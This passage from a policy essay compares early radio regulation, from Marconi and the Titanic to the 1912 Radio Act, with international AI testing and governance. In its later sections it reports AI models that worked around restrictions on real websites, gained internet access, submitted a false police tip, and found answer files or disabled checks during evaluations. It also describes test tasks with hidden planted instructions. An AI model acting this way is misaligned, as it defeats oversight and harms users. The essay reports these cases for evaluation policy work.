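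These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it, and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

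A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. Under the code, developers should use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception resembles Berlin's clause on systems unable to communicate, and its effect depends on how hard developers have to look. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

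Like any rule that depends on market access, the Act has less effect on models that a company keeps in-house. It generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on sale.

### American control without a licence

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

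Like the US government now, the British Post Office in 1904 was bargaining with a company that could not easily refuse, but the resulting agreement stated what the company had to do, what it would receive and when its extra payment would end. Three years later, a minister could quote the terms in Parliament. The American arrangement for AI testing is much less open. The Information reported in November 2026, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government would not disclose details.

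Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to use in an international standard, because other governments cannot easily rely on an American test if they don't know what it covers or what happens when a model fails. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models does show that the US government can act within days when it wants to. A treaty on testing would mainly need to make that power subject to published conditions that apply equally to every developer.

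### Antitrust law and joint safety work

Marconi and Telefunken could settle their differences by dividing customers between them. American AI developers would risk prosecution for such a deal, and some are already being sued over much less. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

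The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts the question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The radio case partly supports that view. The companies had a legitimate reason to share patents, but a broad exemption for "cooperation" could also have covered the division of the German market.

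Guidance could separate agreements about safety testing from agreements about commercial decisions. Customers lose little if developers agree on how many attempts to allow when testing whether an agent leaks information, or share a newly discovered way of breaking a model's safeguards. An agreement on release dates or prices would be much more dangerous to competition. A promise by several developers to delay any model that fails a shared test is harder to classify, because it might prevent a disaster but would also limit what each company sells.

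A government rule would avoid much of this difficulty. Companies that delay a release because the law requires it do not need an agreement with each other. Developers can also ask for such a rule together, since American courts generally protect joint petitions to government, even for measures that would reduce competition.

### What a tested developer could fairly ask for

Marconi's compensation in 1904 was a package, and most of it has some counterpart in AI testing.

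| What Marconi received | Possible counterpart for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| A charge for each message carried | Payment for the staff time and computing that outside testers use |
| An extra charge for seven years | Temporary help with the costs of a new testing duty |
| Secrecy about its apparatus | Limits on what testers may copy or publish |
| Protection for its patent rights | An assurance that granting access does not waive trade secrets |
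| A licence for a fixed term | A deadline for the testers' decision |

Direct payment would probably matter least to developers. Suppose that a test costs a developer $2 million in staff time and computing, and that the model will earn $5 million a day. A 30-day delay would postpone $150 million in revenue, 75 times the cost of the test. A firm deadline would be worth much more to the developer than a refund, and it would pose little risk to the public as long as testers could extend it when they found something serious. Developers would also save time if governments recognised each other's tests, because they could run one agreed test instead of a slightly different one for each government.

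There is a good argument against paying developers anything. Marconi's stations served rivals' ships, so it was reasonable for those ships to pay. A safety test, by contrast, checks for harm that the developer's own product might cause, and companies in other industries often pay for their own inspections. American drug companies have paid fees to the regulator since 1992, and the regulator uses the money to meet agreed targets for review speed. This arrangement would suit the largest AI developers, which can afford the fees. Small developers and those that release their models for free might need an exemption from the fees, though not from the tests.

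The British experience also suggests that a government should be careful what it promises before an international agreement exists. Once the Post Office guaranteed Marconi's extra charge, Britain had a financial reason to press other countries for a surtax, which lost its delegation support in Berlin. If the United States promised its developers lighter tests or protection from lawsuits in return for their cooperation, its negotiators would have a similar reason to ask every other country for the same terms.

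## What the Titanic changed and what was already agreed

The *Titanic* struck ice late on 14 April 1912 and sank early the next morning. By mid-August, governments had signed a new radio treaty in London and the United States had passed its first general radio law. Most of the rules predated the sinking, and several were already in draft when the ship left port, though popular accounts often treat the sinking as the cause of both the treaty and the law.

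### The *Republic* and the first American law

On 23 January 1909, in thick fog off Nantucket, the Italian steamer *Florida* rammed the White Star liner *Republic*. The *Florida* was carrying 830 emigrants, most of them refugees from the Messina earthquake. Howeth recounts that water disabled the *Republic*'s generators, so her only radio operator called for help using storage batteries. A Marconi station on Nantucket heard him and quickly contacted two liners, the *Baltic* and *La Touraine*, which each carried two operators. Rescuers took about 1,650 people off the damaged ships, and only six people from the *Republic* reportedly died.

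Members of Congress introduced three bills within a fortnight, and on 8 February President Roosevelt asked for a law requiring passenger ships to carry radio. The radio companies supported the idea because it would bring them customers without restricting what they did. Shipowners feared that the companies would combine to raise rents, so a later version of the bill let an owner escape the penalty by proving that the companies had done so.

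Congress ran out of time in March 1909 and did not pass the law until 24 June 1910, seventeen months after the collision. From July 1911, an ocean-going ship with 50 or more people aboard had to carry a radio set with a range of at least 100 miles and one skilled operator. Short voyages were exempt.

The law, prompted by a much-admired rescue, put more transmitters on the air by requiring the purchase of radios, but it licensed none of them and set almost no rules for their use. Congressman Roberts of Massachusetts had proposed a board of officials, company representatives and one scientist to write rules for every American station. His supporters submitted hundreds of pages of radio logs as evidence of interference and obscene language. The National Electric Signaling Company, Fessenden's firm, replied, "All that we ask is to be let alone". A committee approved the proposal, but Congress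 never passed it.

### Why the Senate approved the Berlin treaty

The Senate had also not approved the 1906 treaty. In late 1911, as the treaty's members prepared for their next conference, in London, they withdrew the American invitation because the United States had not ratified. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reopened the matter on 21 February 1912. Its hearing lasted only a few hours, and the only opponent was again the National Electric Signaling Company. The Senate approved the treaty on 3 April, twelve days before the *Titanic* sank, and the members then renewed the invitation.

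Howeth attributes the Senate's sudden interest to the lost invitation, as did the trade journal *Electrical World* at the time, and the order of events supports them. The 1910 elections probably helped too, because they had weakened the business interests that opposed regulation. The Navy had also been complaining. In November 1911 Lieutenant Commander David Todd told a meeting of naval engineers that foreign ships and stations took American messages "through courtesy only". The sinking of the Titanic cannot have influenced the vote, although White notes that American membership took effect only on 25 May.

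### One operator, asleep

Another wreck had exposed the weakness of the 1910 law five months before the *Titanic* sank. The steamer *Prinz Joachim* struck a reef in the Bahamas at 3.45 a.m. on 23 November 1911. Six shore stations answered its calls, including one in New York, 1,100 miles away, but no ship did. Many ships had a single operator, who normally slept from 1.30 to 6 a.m. William Jennings Bryan, a former presidential candidate, was aboard, and the following spring he helped speed up a bill to amend the law. Congress was still studying the bill when the *Titanic* sank.

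That night the *Californian* had stopped in drifting ice, no more than 20 miles from the *Titanic*. Her operator, Cyril Evans, was 20 years old and earned $20 a month. In testimony to the US Senate inquiry, quoted by the communication historian Bill Kovarik, Evans said he called the *Titanic* during the evening to warn that his ship was surrounded by ice. The *Titanic*'s operator was busy exchanging passengers' messages with Cape Race in Newfoundland, and told him to shut up. The *Californian* was so close that Evans's signal had drowned out the shore station. Evans took off his headphones at 11.35, after 16 hours on duty, and went to bed before the distress calls came.

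The *Carpathia*'s operator, 58 miles away, heard the *Titanic*'s distress calls only because he had stayed up past the end of his watch, hoping for news from Cape Cod. The *Mount Temple*'s operator was about to shut down when he heard the call, but ice stopped his ship about 14 miles short. The *Carpathia* rescued 712 people, and more than 1,500 died.

Marconi's old policy of refusing rivals' messages did no harm that night. Evans was a Marconi operator, and his warning reached the *Titanic*. The policy had also never applied to distress calls, and the first ship to answer the *Titanic*'s was a German steamer 153 miles away.

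Kovarik also blames the equipment, arguing that Marconi's patents and market power held back designs that would have jammed other ships less. Evans's account supports the point about jamming, but he was asleep when the Titanic sent its distress calls, so a better transmitter would not have helped him hear them.

The next day, afternoon newspapers reported that everyone had been saved. The White Star chairman's message confirming the loss, sent from the *Carpathia*, took three days to reach the company's offices. Many people blamed amateurs for the confusion, but the evidence against them is thin. Howeth writes that "chattering operators" disrupted the *Carpathia*'s contact with the shore, but does not say they were amateurs. Kovarik does not trace the false report to anyone, but mentions that Marconi operators were offered money for their stories and advised not to talk to the press, which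 may explain some of the silence.

### The rules that followed

Governments submitted proposals before the London conference, and the Government Printing Office's *International Radio Telegraph Convention of Berlin* (1912) reprints many of them. Italy left some details open because the conference would not meet until June 1912, which suggests that Italy wrote its proposals well before the Titanic sank. The proposals' exact dates are uncertain, so the last column of this table is partly inferred.

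| Problem | Rule adopted in 1912 | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The *Californian*'s only operator was asleep | Two operators (US ship law, amended 23 July); a continuous watch or fixed listening times, depending on the ship (London) | A bill to amend the US ship law; an Italian proposal for listening times |
| A damaged ship can lose her generators, as the *Republic* did | Emergency power for four hours (US) or six (London) | An Australian proposal for six hours |
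| Other stations disrupted the rescue traffic | The ship in distress controls all radio traffic nearby (London); licences for transmitters and operators (US Radio Act, 13 August) | A finished US licensing bill |
| The *Titanic*'s operator put passengers' messages before an ice warning | The captain has authority over the operator (London) | Unclear |
| Some ships within range had no radio | A recommendation that governments make certain ships carry it (London) | The US law of 1910 |

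Before the *Titanic* sank, Italy had pointed out much the same problem that arose on the *Californian*. Ships had a duty to accept distress calls, but no rule ensured that anyone would be listening. Italy proposed that every ship under way listen for the first fifteen minutes of each hour.

### What London added

The London treaty divided ships into three classes. The first had to listen continuously and carry at least two fully qualified operators. Outside working hours, the second had to listen for the first ten minutes of each hour, and the third had no regular duty to listen. *The Imperial Wireless Scheme* (1912), published in the Marconi Company's magazine, the *Marconigraph*, explained that a junior officer or a trained member of the crew could do the second-class listening, so owners would not need to hire another operator. Stations also had to pause and listen every quarter of an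 hour when they might otherwise miss a distress call.

Second-class ships had to listen for ten minutes an hour. If a ship starts calling at a random moment and calls without a break for T minutes, the chance that its call overlaps with the listening period is (10 + T)/60, up to a maximum of 1. Provided the listener was in range and could make out the signal, a ship that called for 20 minutes would have a 50% chance of making contact, compared with 58% under Italy's fifteen-minute rule. A ship that called for 50 minutes would be certain to make contact. The *Titanic* took nearly three hours to sink, so the second-class rule would probably have been enough to alert the *Californian*. But each government chose the class of its own ships, and a freighter in the third class would not have had to change its practice.

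The cost to small ships partly explains this leniency. Denmark had warned that the existing standard for operators, twenty words a minute, was too hard for ordinary sailors, and that owners who could not afford a specialist would have to give up radio. London created a second-class certificate for slower operators. It also required each member to accept another member's ship licence as evidence that the set met the rules, but port officials could inspect a ship that failed to produce one.

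### Whether Britain had already given way

The conference opened on 4 June. An official note of 12 June, printed in Marconigraph's *Ocean Weather Warnings* (1912), announced that Britain, its dominions, Italy and Japan now accepted that ships must take messages from each other whatever system they used. The full conference had met only once by then, apart from the opening ceremony, so the British had clearly decided before they arrived.

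It is harder to tell whether they had decided before 15 April. Australia, one of the dominions, had already proposed the rule to improve public service. It cited passengers' safety only for its separate proposal on emergency power. The Post Office had owned Britain's coastal stations since 1909, and the Marconi Company had settled its dispute with Telefunken in 1911, so the commercial reasons for resisting had mostly gone. At the conference, the company announced that it had ended its refusal policy. Britain would therefore probably have accepted the rule anyway, but no document cited here proves it.

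The disaster changed the British position on safety. Britain's advance proposal would have limited a station's duty regarding distress calls to those it received, so that nobody could blame a coastal station for calls lost to interference. In June the Postmaster-General, Herbert Samuel, opened the conference by citing the *Titanic* and calling for fuller use of radio at sea, and Britain asked the delegates to give the subject special attention. The delegates left out the proposed limit and extended the duty to distress calls from any source.

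### How much the disaster explains

The clearest effect of the *Titanic* disaster was faster action. Congress amended the ship law 99 days after the sinking and passed the Radio Act three weeks later. Howeth rejects the claim that the disaster was the compelling reason for the Radio Act, because a Senate subcommittee had already completed the bill. He accepts, however, that the disaster ensured its passage. White adds that the Act included several standards from the new London treaty, particularly the licensing of most transmitters. The Senate approved that treaty in less than seven months, while the Berlin treaty had taken nearly five and a half years.

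The haste may have made the law worse. John Bottomley of the American Marconi company, which had opposed the bill, admitted that the new laws made the oceans safer but thought that "more deliberate action" would have produced a better result. The original bill had offered amateurs frequencies above 1,000 kilohertz, but the Act confined them to those above 1,500. Howeth presents this as a change that commercial companies wanted, so it does not prove that lawmakers were punishing amateurs for the *Titanic*.

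The disaster probably caused the conference to concentrate on safety and call for compulsory radio on certain ships. It had nothing to do with the Senate's approval of the Berlin treaty or the duty to exchange messages between ship and shore, and probably little to do with the ship-to-ship rule. The treaty would have needed revision anyway. According to German figures given to the conference, 926 ships other than warships had radio, up from 52 four years earlier.

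### The safety treaty that war overtook

The London delegates had no power to make ships carry radio, so they urged governments to agree on a common basis for national laws. Governments did so at a separate conference, signing the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea on 20 January 1914, 21 months after the sinking. It required ships on international voyages with 50 or more people aboard to carry radio, and it also covered lifeboats and an ice patrol in the North Atlantic.

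The convention was due to take effect in July 1915, but the First World War began in August 1914 and the convention never fully came into force. Some governments put parts of it into their own laws. Governments did not agree on a replacement until 1929. The London radio rules were in force by July 1913, before the war, because they revised an existing treaty at a conference that members had arranged before the Titanic sank.

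### The case for preparing for an AI crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the London research institute Chatham House, argues that rapid progress on global AI rules may be possible only after a crisis. The United States and China put national advantage first, international institutions are weak, and companies hold most of the relevant information. A crisis could make the consequences of inaction too serious to accept, but only for a short time before attention moved on. Wilkinson and colleagues stress that they do not want a crisis to happen.

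Their examples show that a crisis can be severe and still not lead to international cooperation. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks, finance ministries and the G20 were already in place to coordinate a response, and stricter capital rules for banks followed. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its handling of cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act or a plan ready. COVID-19 killed over seven million people by official counts, yet disputes over its origin and over scientific expertise prevented effective cooperation.

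Wilkinson and colleagues expect lasting rules to follow most often when the problem is undeniable, the harm falls equally on all the major powers, and trusted experts and institutions are already in place. The *Titanic* disaster met most of these conditions. The harm was unequal, but it fell heavily on Britain. The ship was British, and the British government had resisted the ship-to-ship rule in 1906.

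The history of radio gives more support to the advice to prepare than to the view that a crisis may have to come first. Governments agreed on the main duty in 1906 without a disaster. But Germany had a commercial motive that has no counterpart in AI testing, so a crisis may matter more for AI than it did for radio.

### Developers acting alone

Some AI incidents in 2026 were serious enough that developers changed their own practices. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

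Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

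Two competitors therefore adopted much the same precaution within weeks of each other. No treaty required it, and either could drop it. Some ships also adopted good radio practices voluntarily. The *Baltic* had two operators in 1909, three years before American law required them. In part, the 1912 law imposed the habits of the better-run ships on the others. An international standard could similarly require developers to run dangerous tests without live internet access, and those that already do so would lose little.

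Cutting a model off from the internet makes a test safer but less realistic, and the model may then recognise more easily that it is being tested. Requiring a second radio operator had no such drawback. The standard would need to allow some tests with tightly controlled internet access, or developers might learn very little about how their agents behave online.

### Would the cause be as clear?

Unlike the loss of a liner, an AI failure can be easy to miss. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The site had marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage, but a more convincing one might have misled detectives for weeks.

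A larger failure, such as a shutdown of payments across several countries, would be obvious at once, but its cause might not be. In 1912 investigators could question Evans, who explained in a few minutes why nobody on the *Californian* had heard the calls. An AI inquiry might have to separate the actions of several companies' agents from those of a human attacker, using records that mostly belong to the developers. If the inquiry took a year, much of the political pressure would probably fade before it finished.

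Some failures would still lead quickly to a specific rule. If a model escaped through an open internet connection, the connection could be closed, just as a ship could carry a second radio operator to cover while the first slept. But nobody has a reliable remedy for a model that behaves well in every test and then causes harm in use. Governments might respond by requiring more of the same tests, which would look decisive without solving the problem.

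They might also blame the wrong people. Much like the amateur radio operators of 1912, small developers and those who publish their models' weights have many critics and few powerful allies. Restricting them could be justified if one of their models had caused the harm. But if nobody knew the cause, large developers might welcome rules that mainly burdened their smaller competitors.

### What to draft beforehand

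Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in separate parts that governments can adopt quickly to suit the crisis. They cite as a precedent an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The United States and others had drafted the amendment years before governments adopted it in 2016. Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have formal emergency powers, with triggers that governments define in advance.

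The most useful draft for an evaluation standard would be narrower. It could require a developer to notify every member's institute within, say, three days of a serious incident, and to preserve the exact version of the model, its instructions and a log of its actions. Without those records, an institute could not reproduce the failure, and an inquiry would depend on the developer's account.

The draft should also have each institute turn the incident into a test and run it on the other leading models within a month, because a fault in one may well exist in several. The draft would have to specify the number of attempts. If a model fails once in 200 attempts on average, an institute needs about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An institute that stopped at 50 would have only a 22% chance, and could easily declare a faulty model safe.

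Emergency restrictions should expire after a year unless governments renew them, so that a rule based on a mistaken first account does not become permanent. The draft also needs a body that can adopt it at an already scheduled meeting. The international network of AI safety institutes could prepare the tests, but governments would have to give it or another body the authority to act on the results. If they waited until after a disaster to do this, they would have too little time to bring even a good text into force, like the negotiators who signed the safety convention in January 1914.

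## Technical rules an inspector could measure

The US Radio Act of August 1912 put a numerical limit on how quickly each burst from a spark transmitter could die away. Bursts that die away quickly cause the most interference, so the limit gave inspectors a way to measure how much a set was likely to cause. The Berlin Regulations of 1906 had given inspectors several things to check with a clock or a meter, but they offered little more than advice on interference.

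### Checks in the 1906 Regulations

In the text printed by the US Department of the Navy, the Regulations assigned two standard wavelengths, 300 and 600 metres, to public traffic with ships. These correspond to frequencies of 1,000 and 500 kilohertz (thousands of oscillations a second). A government could let a coastal station use other wavelengths for long-range or special services, but not those between 600 and 1,600 metres.

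Every ship's operator needed a government certificate. Candidates had to show that they could adjust the apparatus, knew the rules, and could send and receive by ear at 20 words a minute. The ship's set had to reach only 12 words a minute, counting five letters to a word. Speed was a good thing to test because an examiner needed only a clock and a page of text, and examiners in Hamburg and Liverpool would usually have agreed on who had passed.

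The Regulations also limited a ship's set to one kilowatt in normal use. A ship could exceed this if it was more than 300 kilometres from the nearest coastal station or if an obstacle blocked the signal. An inspector in port could measure the set's power, but could not easily tell whether the operator had exceeded the limit at sea without good reason.

An international bureau published a list of stations that gave each one's three-letter call sign, system, wavelengths, normal range, type of receiver, opening hours and charges. As a rule, a ship could call a coastal station only from within 75 per cent of that station's normal range, so it had to be within 150 kilometres of a station with a listed range of 200 kilometres. Range was probably the least reliable entry, because the US Navy's trials had shown that the same set could reach much farther in the Baltic than off the American coast.

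Companies and government services had to keep the originals of messages for at least twelve months, which let investigators examine them even when a complaint arrived late.

Other rules were much harder to check. A ship's set had to be "syntonized", or tuned, but the Regulations did not specify how finely. Stations had to use no more energy than safe communication required, and to avoid disturbing each other "as far as possible". An operator accused of breaking either rule could nearly always dispute the charge. The London treaty of 1912 largely banned the plain aerial, the worst source of damped waves, but otherwise it too required waves to be as pure and as lightly damped as possible.

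### A limit of 0.2

The American Act, which White notes was officially a way to carry out the Berlin treaty, was more exact. It limited a station's logarithmic decrement to 0.2, except in distress traffic.

The logarithmic decrement, d, measures how fast the oscillations in a burst shrink. Each oscillation is e^(−d) times as high as the one before, so when d is 0.2, each is about 82 per cent as high as the last. At that rate, the height falls to 1 per cent of the original after about 23 oscillations (ln(100)/0.2), which takes 46 millionths of a second at 500 kilohertz.

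The spread of the signal follows from the same number, d. One common measure of spread is the width of the frequency band in which the signal's energy is at least half its peak. For a transmitter working at frequency f, this width is roughly fd/π.

| Decrement | Height kept from one oscillation to the next | Oscillations until the burst falls to 1% | Approximate width at 500 kilohertz |
|---|---|---|---|
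| 0.1 | 90% | 46 | 16 kilohertz |
| 0.2 (the legal limit) | 82% | 23 | 32 kilohertz |
| 0.7 | 50% | 7 | 111 kilohertz |

The last row is an invented example of a heavily damped transmitter. Its signal would cover more than three times the width the Act allowed.

If a transmitter radiated on two wavelengths at once, a related rule limited the weaker wave to a tenth of the energy of the stronger one. Radiating on two wavelengths was a common fault when an operator coupled the aerial too tightly to the spark circuit.

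### The wavemeter and the decremeter

A wavemeter is a small tuned circuit with a coil, an adjustable capacitor and a current indicator. The inspector placed it near the transmitter and turned the capacitor until the current peaked. The meter was then tuned to the transmitter's frequency, and its scale gave the wavelength. A second peak showed that the transmitter was also radiating at a second wavelength.

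To find the decrement, the inspector noted the capacitor's value at the peak, C, and then turned it each way until the energy in the meter had fallen by half. With a lightly damped signal this took only a small turn. If the two half-energy values are C₁ and C₂, then

d(transmitter) + d(meter) = (π/2) × (C₂ − C₁)/C.

Suppose C is 1,000 units and the half-energy points are 140 units apart. The two decrements then add up to about 0.22. If the meter's own decrement is 0.04, the transmitter's is 0.18 and the set is legal. Frederick Kolster of the US Bureau of Standards, the national measurement laboratory, designed a portable decremeter with a scale that showed the decrement directly, so inspectors didn't have to calculate it.

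The result did not depend on who had made the set or on what the inspector thought of the company. A manufacturer could also take the same measurement before selling a set to find out whether it would pass.

### Interference within the limit

A legal transmitter could still cause interference. Two ships transmitting at once on 600 metres would drown each other out, however sharp their signals were. The decrement is also unrelated to power, so a strong transmitter could overwhelm a nearby receiver.

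The 1906 Regulations dealt with shared wavelengths by making operators take turns. Before calling, a ship's operator had to listen and wait for a pause. If nobody answered three calls made two minutes apart, the operator had to wait half an hour before trying again. An inspector who came aboard in port could not measure compliance with these rules.

An operator could also put a compliant transmitter out of compliance after the inspector left, for example by tightening the coupling in the hope of more range. Inspectors probably also did little to enforce the decrement limit. White records that the American service grew from three inspectors to nine districts in 1912, each with an inspector at a major port, but that for the next decade the inspectors concentrated on making sure ships had the proper equipment.

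The rules deliberately made an exception for distress, allowing a ship in trouble to adjust its set to cause as much interference as possible. The broad signal, normally a fault, was useful in an emergency. An inspector therefore could not tell from a single reading whether a station was using its set properly.

### Comparing instruments between countries

International wavelength rules only work if a wave measured as 600 metres in Berlin also measures 600 metres in Washington. This was fairly easy to check, because a laboratory could calculate a wavemeter's scale from the dimensions of its coil and capacitor, and two laboratories could measure the same distant station at the same time.

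Laboratories in different countries could also compare their standards by measuring the same object. In 1923 the American physicist Walter Cady carried quartz resonators, crystals that vibrate at a nearly constant frequency, to laboratories in Italy, France and Britain to compare their wavelength standards with the American one. If two laboratories got clearly different results from the same crystal, at least one of them had a faulty standard.

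### The Network's guide to AI testing

AI testing has no numerical limit like radio's 0.2. The closest thing to a common technical rulebook is *Best Practice*, a guide released in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guide gives outside evaluators advice that is not legally binding, and it covers tests that a computer grades.

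The evaluator should first decide what the result is for and then define the construct, the specific ability the test is meant to measure. For example, an evaluator might want to know whether a model could help an attacker break into a company's network. A multiple-choice quiz on computer security is cheap and easy to grade, but it measures what the model knows rather than whether it can help carry out an attack. A model might score 95% on the quiz and still fail after the third step of a real break-in. The quiz would then have poor construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the intended ability. The Network warns that automatic grading makes this mistake more likely, because it favours whatever a machine can easily score.

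The protocol fixes the questions, the wording, how the model is queried and the scoring. The scoring rules should be the same for every model. Wording is less clear-cut, because instructions that work well for one model may work poorly for another. An evaluator comparing two models therefore has to choose between giving both the same instructions and giving each the instructions that work best for it.

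Elicitation is the search for those instructions. The Network treats it as an experiment and suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets. The evaluator explores with two to five questions, tunes the wording and settings on 70–80% of them, and keeps the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final score. Tuning and scoring on the same questions is one of the most common and serious mistakes, because the chosen wording may happen to suit only those questions.

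Separating the questions this way makes the final score less precise, because fewer questions count toward it. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 5 to explore, 145 to tune and 50 for the final score. If the model gets 25 of the 50 right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 64%. A second laboratory that repeated the work with a different 50 questions could easily report 60%, even if neither laboratory had made a mistake.

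The last step is debugging. A model may find an answer file left in the test environment, look up the answers online or disable a check it would have failed. The company running the model may have compressed it to save computing, so that the evaluator unknowingly tests a weaker version. An average score can hide both problems. The Network therefore advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failed or strange runs, and to keep full logs with the exact model version and settings. Like telegrams stored for a year, these records let others investigate later.

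### What the guide leaves out

The guide excludes tests of AI agents, attempts to break through a model's safeguards, and propensity tests, which measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. It also excludes assessments that need subject experts, studies of whether a model makes people better at a task, and open-world evaluations, which test models on messy real-world work. The mock-company test from the first section falls outside the guide both because it tests an agent and because it measures a propensity.

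The Network's first shared rulebook mainly covers the easier kinds of test, though the Network says that many of its practices also apply to agents and points readers to other guides. Starting with the easier tests is sensible because new evaluators are likely to run them first, but a government worried about agents that leak secrets or attack computers would need much more.

The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it sets no pass mark. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) explains why one would be hard to set. People use a model inside a larger product, with its own filters, tools and data, and the same weakness can matter little in one product and a lot in another. For example, a customer-service agent that invents a fact might promise a refund that does not exist. Instead of a universal threshold, Singapore AISI suggests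 naming failures that are never acceptable and otherwise comparing a product with its earlier versions, similar products or people doing the same work.

This advice is reasonable for a company deciding whether to launch a product, but a treaty needs a rule that two governments can apply in the same way. The 0.2 limit was also arbitrary, since a set at 0.21 was hardly more disruptive than one at 0.20, but it was useful partly because it gave everyone the same limit. The obvious candidates for a fixed limit in AI testing are the failures that no government would accept, if governments can agree on a short list of them and on how many attempts a tester must make.

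The members have made more progress on how to report a test. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, reports that participants agreed evaluators should state their objectives, publish methods that others can repeat, and describe each test separately, including the elicitation. A standard report containing these items would be the nearest counterpart to the radio station list. But the participants did not agree on how flexible a template should be, or on how much to publish when details could help others reproduce a dangerous ability.

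### The joint testing exercises

The Network's members have also tested models together. In one exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), they examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in nine other languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

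The third exercise turned to agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led another on hacking. They say the main aim was to learn how to test agents, and they identify the models only by letters.

For fraud and leaks, the testers used 156 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that contained a trap, such as reading a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were imitations, so nothing the agent did could cause real harm. Human annotators and two other AI models judged each run.

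| Measure | Lowest result for any language | Highest result for any language |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed by Model A (larger, closed weights) | 33% | 57% |
| Tasks passed by Model B (smaller, open weights) | 14% | 35% |
| Judge C's disagreement with humans | 15% | 36% |
| Judge D's disagreement with humans | 23% | 41% |

Model A's average pass rate was 46%, but not all of its failures involved dangerous behavior. In innocent tasks with a trap, refusing to do the work counted as a failure, and in some of them so did being unable to use the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out. The score therefore mixes dangerous behavior with lack of skill, which is the kind of problem that the advice on construct validity is meant to prevent. Seah and colleagues themselves recommend separate pass rates for each type of task.

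With 156 tasks, chance could move a pass rate near 46% by about eight percentage points either way. Model A's gap between 33% and 57% is too large to be chance, but it does not prove that the model is safer in one language than another.

### Why the teams disagreed

Singapore ran the main tests of fraud and leaks, and teams from different countries marked the results, mostly in their own languages. Three other teams checked the English marking, but in the other languages a low score could have come from either a strict team or a badly behaved agent. Radio inspectors would have faced the same problem if each country had measured a different transmitter with its own wavemeter.

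The annotators disagreed on some judgments. They were unsure, for example, whether an agent should send personal data to a doctor without removing the name, or whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some marked every run as a pass or fail, while others more readily marked a doubtful run "not applicable". This affects the headline pass rate, which is the number of passes divided by all tasks. Marking ten borderline runs "not applicable" instead of passing them lowers the score by more than six points.

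Translation caused further differences. Sometimes the translators changed a name in a task but not in the tool that the agent needed, so the tool failed. Some of the imitation tools also worked differently from the real ones. For example, the agents searched a copy of the code-sharing site GitHub with commands that work on the real site but not on the copy.

The AI judges were generally more lenient than the humans, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. The judges classified one request to move money from stolen accounts as innocent. They also tended to pass an agent that began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, which the humans counted as partial compliance. The French team noticed that the judges had been told to decide whether each task was malicious, although the testers already knew. The team wrote a version of the instructions without that step, which looks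 like an easy improvement.

### Settings that changed the hacking results

Three teams ran the hacking tests, one each from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) also records the AI Office's part. The teams gave two open models, E and F, 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench test and 79 tasks from the Intercode test. All the teams began with the same settings, including ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, then changed one setting at a time.

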